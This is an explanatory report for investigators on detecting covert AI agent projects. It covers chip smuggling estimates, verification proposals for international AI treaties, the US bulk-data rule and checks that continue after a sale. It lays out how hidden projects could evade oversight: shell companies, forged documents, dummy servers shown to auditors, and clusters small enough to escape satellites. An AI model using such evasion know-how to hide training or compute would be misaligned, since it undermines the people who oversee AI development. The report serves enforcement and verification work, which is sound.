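Recruiters often don't name the client in their first message to a job candidate because they fear that the candidate or a rival will approach the client directly. Before signing anything, the candidate should know the employer's name, who will pay the salary and who will own the work. The candidate can check the employer by calling it on a number found independently of the recruiter, speaking to the person who would supervise the job, and looking up the age of the company's website.

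Former officials and engineers should also be wary of a consultancy that pays generously for a short report based on public information and then asks for something only an insider would know. A candidate who gets such a request should stop, keep the messages and tell the former employer's security office. The messages and payment details may be the only evidence of who approached them.

### The US rule on bulk data transfers

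Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has required American data vendors to restrict access to sensitive personal data by "countries of concern", namely China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, and people who mainly live there.

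The rule prohibits American companies from selling or licensing large amounts of sensitive data about Americans to any of these parties. It permits some contracts with suppliers, employees and investors who would get access to such data, but only if the company meets set security requirements. The threshold depends on the type of data:

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genetic data | 100 US persons |
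| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images | 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | 1,000 US devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 US persons |
| Combinations of identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers | 100,000 US persons |

The limit applies to the total over 12 months, so a buyer can't avoid it by splitting an order into smaller ones. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

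Suppose a vendor has filmed 1,500 Americans doing office tasks, with their faces visible. If the images count as biometric identifiers, the vendor may not sell the recordings to a company that is half owned by a Chinese firm. If it sells them to any other foreign buyer, the contract must forbid passing them on to a country of concern or a covered person, and the vendor must report any known or suspected breach within 14 days. The reporting duty is useful against front companies because it continues after the sale and applies even when the buyer's own papers are in order.

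The vendor is liable if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was dealing with a covered person, so it has to look into ownership, as with chips. Since October 2025, companies that carry out restricted transactions must also have a written compliance programme, undergo an annual audit and keep records for ten years. An investigator can ask for those records.

The rule protects information about people, so it does not cover most agent training data, such as a simulated web shop with invented customers, a set of programming problems or a grading scheme for legal research. A vendor could sell all of these to a foreign buyer without asking who owned the buyer, if no sanctions or export rule applied. The rule would also not cover a sale to a hidden project inside the United States, even if the data included recordings of thousands of faces.

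## Judge whether hidden purchases serve a forbidden agent project

An investigator who has traced chips, rented computing and data orders to one buyer needs three findings to conclude that it is running a secret agent project: the buyer is hidden, it is breaking a rule, and it is building an autonomous agent. Evidence for one of these findings often doesn't support the others.

### Evidence for each finding

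| Finding | Evidence that supports it | Clearest public example |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is hidden | Money or instructions from someone the seller never heard of; a nominee agreement | Hao Global, which bought chips with money from China |
| The buyer is breaking a rule | The rule's text and dates, false statements, proof of what the buyer knew | Hsu's guilty plea in October 2025 |
| The buyer is building an autonomous agent | Training code and logs, orders for training environments, the engineers' testimony | None |

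A buyer can hide a purchase without breaking a rule, for instance by ordering servers through an agent so that competitors don't learn its plans. Open purchases can also break rules, and the openly arranged Jakarta deal may have needed a licence under BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule. The export prosecutions don't depend on what the chips computed.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that small-scale chip smuggling would warrant a weaker response than an illegal training run. An inspector who reports a smuggling case as a secret agent project may set off a dispute between governments over something a customs fine could have settled.

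Whether proving a breach also proves there is an agent depends on the wording of the rule. Under a general ban on agents, it would. But several published proposals instead limit the amount of computing used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and others, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals. Unless such a treaty made exceptions, a developer could break it by training a model that has nothing to do with agents, and a small agent might stay below the limit.

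### What hardware, data and job descriptions reveal

Hardware purchases are poor evidence that a buyer is building an agent. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model to benefit society and training one for crime take the same chips and differ at most in their code and data. Shavit also knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network at all. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors would struggle to classify a chip's work from its power consumption if a government were trying to mislead them. They think temporary access to the code could make this classification feasible.

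Data orders are better evidence of what the buyer is building. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) names high-quality training environments as an example of data that advances AI capabilities, and suggests that governments might try to stop such data from spreading. The investigator should read the order's specification as well as the invoice. An order for a thousand simulated office tasks, each lasting several hours and with programs that score whether the software finished without help, suggests an agent, whereas an order for labelled X-ray images suggests a different product.

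Job descriptions vary even more in how useful they are. An investigator learns almost nothing from an advertisement for a "machine learning engineer", but can tell roughly what the project is from one that asks for experience of training models on long computer tasks. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. A little-known company that hires a dozen of them is therefore more conspicuous than one that buys a dozen servers. He also suggests that governments use financial intelligence to look for hiring and chip rentals by organisations they already suspect.

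This evidence may become weaker. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, so a project might need far fewer people. Even a specific order may come from a lawful business, such as a laboratory that tests other companies' agents for safety. To prove that the buyer is building an agent, investigators need the training code, the logs, the model or someone who worked on it. They have a fair chance of finding some of this in a search, since researchers usually record their ideas and experiments.

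### How many flagged buyers are covert

Even a good check will mostly flag honest buyers if covert ones are rare. The numbers in the example below are all invented because nobody knows the real share of covert buyers.

Suppose that 1,000 companies order AI servers and 10 of them are covert. A check flags 80 per cent of covert buyers and 5 per cent of honest ones:

Covert buyers flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8

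Honest buyers flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Share of flagged buyers who are covert: 8 / (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14 per cent

About six in seven of the flagged companies are honest, so a flagged buyer is about 14 per cent likely to be covert. Flagging 80 per cent of covert buyers does not make that likelihood 80 per cent, because it also depends on how many honest buyers there are. A 14 per cent likelihood gives the seller good reason to ask questions, but does not justify accusing the buyer.

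Now suppose that the investigator runs a second, independent check on the flagged companies, perhaps of who paid. It flags 50 per cent of covert buyers and 2 per cent of honest ones:

Covert buyers flagged twice: 8 × 0.50 = 4

Honest buyers flagged twice: 49.5 × 0.02 ≈ 1

Share who are covert: 4 / (4 + 1) ≈ 80 per cent

That would probably justify an inspection. But six of the ten covert buyers passed at least one of the checks, so an authority shouldn't treat everyone else as cleared. The result also depends heavily on how many buyers are assumed to be covert. If only one of the 1,000 were, a buyer that failed both checks would have about a 29 per cent chance of being covert.

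#### Two checks that rely on one false document

The 80 per cent figure holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose a covert buyer has registered companies at the addresses of honest firms. The Singapore design firm was in this position when Swiftdata gave the firm's unit as a registered address. The first check looks for addresses shared with suspect companies, and the second is a risk score from a commercial database that uses the same company register. An honest firm with a false entry against its address would then fail both.

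If such entries account for 10 of the 49.5 honest companies that failed the first check, the second check flags all 10 of them again, plus 2 per cent of the other 39.5:

4 / (4 + 10 + 0.8) ≈ 27 per cent

In the extreme case, the second check flags the same companies as the first, and the figure stays at 14 per cent however many more databases the investigator consults. Before treating two warnings as independent, the investigator should trace each one to its original document. A bank transfer and a register entry normally have different origins, but two commercial databases often draw on the same source.

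A covert buyer can also use one forged document, such as a lease, to pass checks by both the seller and an outside auditor.

#### From a covert buyer to an agent project

These figures still concern only whether a buyer is covert. Suppose that one covert buyer in five is building a forbidden agent. Four of the five companies that failed both independent checks are covert, so the expected number building such an agent is 0.8, or 16 per cent of the five.

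Suppose further that 60 per cent of agent projects order training environments from outside, and only 3 per cent of other buyers do. If one of the five companies has placed such an order, the chance that it is building an agent rises to

(0.8 × 0.60) / (0.8 × 0.60 + 4.2 × 0.03) ≈ 79 per cent.

A single data order can therefore be stronger evidence of the buyer's purpose than any number of further checks on the company's address. How strong depends on how unusual such orders are. If ordinary companies start training their own agents and 15 per cent of the other buyers order environments, the figure drops to 43 per cent.

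### Other reasons to hide a purchase

An investigator should test the more ordinary explanations for a buyer's secrecy, each of which would leave its own records, before concluding that the buyer has a forbidden project.

To reduce its taxes, a corporate group may own its servers through a subsidiary in a low-tax country and lease them to the company that uses them. This explains an unfamiliar name on the order, but not a false statement about where the machines will run. A genuine tax structure also has to satisfy a tax office, so the lease, payments and accounts should agree, and the tax adviser's papers should predate the order.

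**Trade secrecy.** A developer may not want rivals to know the size of its next cluster, but it should still be willing to tell an authority in confidence. Inspection is more sensitive, because what inspectors see to confirm compliance may also reveal secrets. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies this point to AI agreements, drawing on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare. Shavit would treat refusing agreed verification steps as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That seems fair under his scheme, which lets inspectors test a training record without seeing the raw data. It would be much less fair to a company that turned away inspectors who wanted to copy everything.

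A buyer may hide its purchases because of sanctions unrelated to AI. A sanctioned bank or oil company may be unable to buy American servers for any purpose, including payroll. It might then use the same kinds of front company as an AI project, and its purchases would be both hidden and in breach of a rule. If the front also orders aircraft parts or machine tools for the same customer, the sanctions are probably the reason for the secrecy.

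A smuggler may buy restricted chips only to resell them at a profit, without caring what they are used for. Signs of this include many customers, quick turnover and unopened boxes. But one of those customers could be running an agent project, so the investigator still has to trace the chips to the end user.

**A permitted narrow system.** A drug company or trading firm may hide its purchases while training a lawful model for a single task. Its servers may look the same as those of a forbidden project, but its data should differ. A drug company, for example, buys or produces measurements of molecules and has chemists who can explain them. If it also buys simulated office tasks, the investigator should ask how they relate to its drug research.

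Several of these explanations can be true at once. A sanctioned company might buy from a smuggler and also want to pay less tax. An explanation that the buyer offers only after an inspector contacts it deserves less weight than one its older records support.

### Chip records and intelligence in proposals for AI agreements

Since 2023, researchers have studied how governments could verify compliance with an agreement to limit AI. No such agreement is in force, so they draw their conclusions from design studies, estimates and experience with other treaties. Their proposals differ in how much they rely on chip records and on intelligence agencies.

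Shavit relies mainly on chip records. His scheme needs a directory of who owns every data-centre chip, so that inspectors can pick chips at random and check what they have been computing. He estimates the effort needed to catch a training run of about 10^25 operations, roughly half the estimated size of GPT-4's, within 30 days of its end. With 10 million chips in the world, a 90 per cent chance of success would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this means

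232,000 / 1,000 = 232 inspectors,

fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as he assumed, which would roughly double the number. But inspectors can only sample chips that are in the directory. Shavit acknowledges that buyers already hold hundreds of thousands of older chips, some of which governments may be unable to find. A chip that reached its user through a front company poses the same problem unless the directory follows it through every resale.

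Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They assume that the violator is a government with ample resources, which could hide a building and split one training run among several sites. The chip supply chain is easier to watch because it has few manufacturers. Their approach requires governments to locate existing chips and prevent smuggling. The export cases show that this is difficult even for a government that can prosecute.

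Wasil and colleagues combine ten methods so that one may catch what another misses. Five, including the analysis of customs data and of financial transactions, need no permission from the suspected country. They would search customs data for a region that imports far more chips than its declared data centres need. (Bloomberg similarly compared Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count of its machines.) Wasil and colleagues name shell corporations as a weakness of financial monitoring, and they warn that methods used from outside a country have limited ability to detect software violations. Customs and bank records could therefore help show that a buyer is hidden, and might show a breach of a hardware limit, but they would seldom reveal an AI agent.

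The nuclear record is a reason not to leave the search for secret sites to intelligence agencies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on facilities governments had declared. Some negotiators assumed national intelligence agencies would find any others and report them. That assumption failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared facilities. Inspectors learned of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same type of agreement.

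The IAEA later gained wider powers, and Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, though a programme that stayed secret would not appear in the record. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries under the strengthened system for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Scher nevertheless considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects. According to the draft treaty, this is partly because building and running a data centre involves researchers, hardware vendors and cooling technicians, and interviewing any of them may reveal an undeclared site. The draft also assumes that governments would sign only if concern about AI were widespread, in which case some insiders would probably come forward.

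Baker and Scher disagree less than this suggests. British and American intelligence agencies penetrated Khan's network, so Scher has good reason to value intelligence. Iraq shows that a treaty also needs another way to catch what those agencies miss. Chip records are the better foundation because governments can start keeping them before they suspect anyone, though informants may still be the first to notice that a record is false.

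### Whether a secret project could stay hidden

The more optimistic authors mostly have large projects in mind. Baker expresses "qualified optimism" about verifying rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, provided governments first develop secure ways to inspect the hardware and set up at least a partial system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions, but still concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

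Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most unconcealed sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, a number that draws about 10 megawatts. At that size, a fairly small building needs unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also hard to interpret, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw steady power day and night, as data centres do.

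Deliberate concealment makes the estimate much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the largest to be hard to conceal. They derive a rough upper bound from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million. This bound is very loose, because a chip whose owner researchers haven't identified may belong to an ordinary small company. *How to Catch a GPU* offers a more hopeful view of new chips, arguing that so few companies make them that governments could track every chip, or halt production if tracking failed.

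Research on concealed sites is at an early stage. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that nobody had seriously investigated whether underwater data centres, one proposed type, could be detected.

Scher is more pessimistic because he considers research as well as large training runs. He cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than a single server of eight H100 chips provides. He knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small, and he calls secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect. If it ran the larger experiments on a monitored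 cluster, inspectors could look for unfamiliar training methods in the code.

The authors therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. None of them claims that inspectors could find every small cluster, and Scher accepts that larger ones are easier to detect. They disagree mainly about how much a project could achieve while staying small.

For an agent project, the answer may be quite a lot. It could start from a published model, so the relevant limit in the draft treaty would be 10^23 operations of further training. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100 H100 chips would reach that limit in

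10^23 / (100 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 29 days.

A project of this size could break the proposed rule, though a month of training would not necessarily produce a capable autonomous agent. Satellites and power records would be of little use in finding it, so the investigator would have to rely on the sale of a dozen or so servers, the orders for data and environments, and the people who knew about them.

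## Estimate how much hidden buying goes undetected

Purchases that investigators miss can only be estimated, and researchers have done this for one market, the smuggling of AI chips into China. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China and excludes computing rented abroad.

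### Two counts of the same chips

Smuggled chips have to leave the legal supply chain and then reach someone in China, so Epoch estimated the total from evidence at each point. It based one estimate on reports of diverted or missing chips and the other on chips on sale in China.

The diversion count starts from 12 cases in which, according to prosecutors or journalists, chips left the lawful supply chain or went missing by the end of 2025. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the H100-equivalents, or 89 per cent. The other ten cases range from 10,000 chips down to six, which Semafor wrote in 2024 that a student had carried through Singapore customs for $600. Epoch left out shipments that the authorities are known to have stopped, so it counted only the 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case that are believed to have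 reached China.

The resale count multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Grunewald and Fist developed this method in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Selling the chips is legal in China, so many sellers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* reports that several traders said customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and that one showed evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000. The main evidence for 2025 is a Financial Times investigation that put three months of smuggling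 at $1 billion, as summarised in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

For 2024, Epoch used the CNAS ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. A reasonable middle value for such wide ranges is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which gives about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips

Epoch also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, while end users arrange the rest themselves:

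117,000 / 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

Epoch's combined figure for 2024 is somewhat higher, at 169,000 chips. The inputs are very uncertain. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

### The diversion count by hand

Some of the reports behind the 282,000 may be false or exaggerated. Epoch assumes that about 80 per cent of what they allege is accurate:

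282,000 × 0.80 = 225,600

The next step is to divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light.

| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2,256,000 |
| 25 per cent | 902,400 |
| 80 per cent | 282,000 |

The estimate changes eightfold depending on the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch's central value of 25 per cent draws on studies of tax evasion (25 per cent detected) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Epoch expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That is plausible for a company like Hao Global, whose bank records covered everything it bought. But Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which suggests a low detection rate.

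"Undetected" here means only that a case isn't public. For example, BIS had put a hold on Company-1's shipments months before the Supermicro indictment, and other investigations may be under way now.

The article's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25, but its footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5. The medians are so close that the choice between them hardly affects the central estimate, but using 60 per cent instead of 80 in the calculation above raises the low end from 282,000 to 376,000.

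Epoch's own median for the diversion side is about 530,000, well below the 902,400 in the table. The main reason is that Epoch discounts the two largest cases separately before applying the general discount. It assumes that between half and all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Taking the middle of each range gives:

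Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.50 ≈ 55,000

Other cases: about 30,000

Total: 191,000 × 0.80 / 0.25 ≈ 611,000

The remaining difference probably comes from Epoch's simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random from its range. The median result need not match a single calculation using the middle value of each range.

The estimate depends heavily on whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. If none did, the same calculation gives about 435,000. If we also assume that only half of Supermicro's servers arrived and that the public already knows of 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total falls to about 100,000. Epoch says the true figure almost certainly exceeds 300,000, which seems too confident when its own ranges allow a total of about 100,000.

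Using one detection rate for every scheme is also questionable. At 25 per cent, the method adds three undetected chips for each one it accepts as smuggled. Because most of the known chips come from two very large cases, this implies several more unreported schemes of that size. A scheme worth billions of dollars is probably easier to notice than one worth a few million, so the method may overstate how much large-scale smuggling goes undetected.

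### How Epoch combines the counts

The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the diversion estimate has a median of 530,000. Epoch gives more weight to the diversion estimate because it uses indictments with specific quantities, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure.

This happens because Epoch averages random draws from the two sides, and both have a long tail of very high values. Suppose each side were equally likely to give 200, 500 or 2,000, for a median of 500. The averages of the nine possible pairs would be 200, 350, 350, 500, 1,100, 1,100, 1,250, 1,250 and 2,000, with a median of 1,100. Epoch's real distributions are less extreme, and the effect is much smaller.

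Averaging also narrows the interval, because very low draws seldom occur on both sides at once. The diversion side alone runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million and the resale side from 230,000 to 2.3 million, yet the combined interval starts at 290,000. This narrowing would be justified if the two counts had unrelated errors, but five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and much of the evidence on both sides comes from the same few newspaper investigations. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

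### Estimates that borrow from one another

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, used that figure and added its own simulation for 2025. (Epoch dates the article to April 2025, but it discusses the Supermicro indictment of March 2026.) The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

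| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The 2024 figures in the first two rows differ only because ChinaTalk and Epoch converted the same chips to H100 equivalents differently. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100, while Epoch adjusted for the slower A100s among them to reach its figure of 103,000.

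The three groups' estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate, and Epoch's resale count uses the CNAS method and many of its numbers. Epoch's diversion count is the most independent, but it also relies partly on news reports that CNAS had used. Similar results from the three groups are therefore only weak evidence that their shared assumptions are right.

A single case can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. CNAS (2023) had guessed that hundreds of chips, or possibly the low thousands, would be smuggled in 2023. Smuggling probably grew a great deal in 2024, but reporters also began to look for it.

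ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI computing power in two ways, by adding up the chips and by working out what the country's models would need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is a weak test of the smuggling estimate, because smuggling accounts for only 16 per cent of the total and halving it would not noticeably affect the match.

Customs statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the roughly $31,000 per chip implied by Epoch's Supermicro figures, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Smuggling could explain the difference, because a smuggler has a reason to hide the destination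 when goods leave Malaysia but less reason to hide their origin when they reach China. But import statistics often go by where goods were made, so Malaysian-made servers that reached China through another country could also explain part of it.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has a much higher estimate. It puts the restricted Nvidia hardware that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The number of chips in the title is the magazine's conversion, which assumes 1,000 watts per chip. Depending on the chip models and whether the power figure includes the rest of the server, 1.5 gigawatts could be about 1.2 million to almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Only the lower part of that range falls within Epoch's interval.

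Press reports sometimes disagree on what Epoch found. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes to Epoch an estimate of about two million chips for 2024 and 2025, more than four times the 466,000 in the April article. Citations of Epoch's figures should include the date and specify whether they count chips or H100-equivalents.

### Nvidia's denials and its chief executive's admission

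Nvidia long dismissed reports of chip smuggling as "tall tales" and claimed there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). It later called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported.

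On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reports that he also spoke of "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and its customers. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he answered that his earlier statements were not a lie and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

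The admission is more credible than the denials because it went against Nvidia's interest. Huang told the senators that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reported. A manufacturer that seldom checks buyers that far down the chain will have little evidence of smuggling even when it happens. But Warren pointed out that the smuggling was already front-page news when Nvidia denied it, so the company had reason to check.

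His testimony does not establish how much smuggling there is. "A drop in the bucket" could fairly describe 3 per cent of the world's AI computing, but the same chips make up a third of China's.

### From a national total to one hidden project

A national total does not measure how many chips any one buyer holds. The 660,000 H100-equivalents could be in 66 clusters of 10,000 or spread across thousands of start-ups and universities. Semafor wrote in 2024 that the quantities on sale were too small for a technology giant but could be enough for a start-up or a smaller research institution.

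A buyer in this market would need 40 orders of 250 to gather 10,000 chips, and each order would add payments, deliveries and people who might reveal the scheme. The buyer would also have to combine the different batches into one working cluster. ChinaTalk questions how much of the smuggled hardware is usable in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service it.

Some hidden buyers place large orders. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, cites journalists who interviewed people in eight smuggling networks in 2024. Each network gave evidence that it had completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million, or roughly 2,000 chips at the prices then reported. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. Those chips were made to a customer's own design, so that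 route would be of little use to a buyer without a processor design and a factory willing to make it.

Grunewald and Fist retell a case from the same 2024 investigation in which a single company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100 chips for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company form a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented data-centre space to satisfy any inspector from Nvidia. The chips went to China some weeks later. According to Epoch, the order was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. The account comes from a smuggler, and no court has tested it.

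At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 2,400 H100 chips could perform

2,400 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 7.4 × 10^24 operations

in 90 days, about twice what DeepSeek-V3 took. Yet this order is less than 1 per cent of even the low end of Epoch's interval. A low national estimate would therefore not rule out a capable secret project, and a high one would not show that any exists.

Epoch's detection rate doesn't give the chance of finding such a project either, because it is a share of chips, not buyers. If one hidden buyer has 50,000 chips and 99 others have 500 each, an authority that finds only the large buyer has detected about half of the chips but only one buyer in a hundred. To judge how likely a project is to stay hidden, an investigator would need to know how many buyers of its size the authorities have found, and no public source gives that number.

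The resale count is particularly likely to miss a covert project. Reporters can find sellers who advertise, but a project that arranges its own imports has no reason to. Epoch allows for such buyers by assuming that they account for about 18 per cent of smuggled chips, which at its resale median comes to

700,000 × 0.18 = 126,000 H100-equivalents.

That is an assumption about chips nobody has seen. Epoch keeps it fairly low because every known diversion case went through middlemen, but those cases are also the easiest to discover.

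Rented computing is even harder to estimate. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users can access about one million H100-equivalents abroad, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. Much of this renting is open, as in Jakarta, so the figure does not measure hidden tenants. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

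The detection rate might also be quite different under a ban on agents. Chip buyers in China hide from American sellers and officials, but they have much less need to hide from their own government. A project that broke its own country's ban would also have to deceive local inspectors, power companies and tax offices, which should make it easier to find. If the government ran the project, those offices might help conceal it.

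## Choose checks that continue after the sale

An export licence covers one sale, but the buyer can resell the chips, move them or rent them out for years afterwards. To keep track of them, regulators need checks that continue after delivery. The table compares seven measures that governments and companies use or have proposed.

| Measure | What it observes | Which intermediaries it sees through | Cost | How it has failed or could fail |
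|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | The machines present on one day | Everyone between the seller and the site | Staff, travel, the host country's consent | Auditors accepted replicas in the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege |
| Chip registry with transfer reports | The declared owner and place of each chip | Resellers that report truthfully | Paperwork for every resale | False or missing reports |
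| Location verification | A chip's greatest possible distance from a known server | All resellers, but not the tenant | By one estimate, under $1 million over several years | Chips that do not answer; neighbouring sites that look the same |
| Maker's telemetry | Identity, condition and location of running machines | All resellers, but not the tenant | Free to the operator | Boxed machines send nothing |
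| Power and import disclosure | Electricity use and declared imports at a site | Owners of record, because the meter runs whoever owns the machines | Low for a large site | Small clusters; goods under a false description |
| Informant rewards | Instructions, payments and purpose | Potentially all, including data vendors and recruiters | A share of the fines | No reward if nobody can pay the fine |
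| Listing a company | Nothing; it blocks sales to a name | None while BIS suspends its Affiliates Rule | Low for the government | The owner trades under another name |

### Site visits and the staff to make them

An end-use check is a visit or test after the sale to see whether the goods are at the location, and with the user, that the buyer declared. An inspector at the site doesn't need to trust any reseller's paperwork. But a visit covers only one day, and a buyer who knows the date can prepare for it, as someone allegedly did with the dummy servers.

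The Chip Security Act, a US bill that was close to a final vote in December 2026, would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a way to secure exported chips. That wording comes from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version the congressman offered to the annual defence bill in June. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that periodic visits need not be random, so a buyer could move goods before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The Commerce Department could address it with regulations that require visits at a day's notice and let the inspector choose which machines to switch on.

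It would still need the staff. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and that sum also paid for licensing, rule-writing and investigations inside the United States. If the one officer whom Grunewald and Fist counted for Southeast Asia and Australasia managed three visits a week for 46 weeks, the total would be

3 × 46 = 138 visits a year,

in a region that includes four of the five countries where BIS considers diversion more likely. Visits on this scale work only if some other check tells the officer where to go.

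Nvidia also inspects customers' sites after delivery and says it will continue to do so. A customer can refuse a supplier's inspectors more easily than a government's, but the supplier can respond by ending sales, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed.

### A register of chips and their owners

A chip registry would record the owner and location of each chip by serial number, and owners would report every resale. Makers could supply the first entry from their sales records. If both the seller and the buyer have to report a resale, a single false report creates a mismatch. Suppose a reseller in Bangkok reports that it sold 400 chips to a company in Jakarta, which reports receiving 250. The registry's staff would then know to ask both companies about the other 150.

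Huizenga's bill would let Commerce keep such a record for exported AI chips, listing each chip's location and current end user. Commerce could demand the information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. Because the bill would not require a registry, it could pass without Commerce ever creating one.

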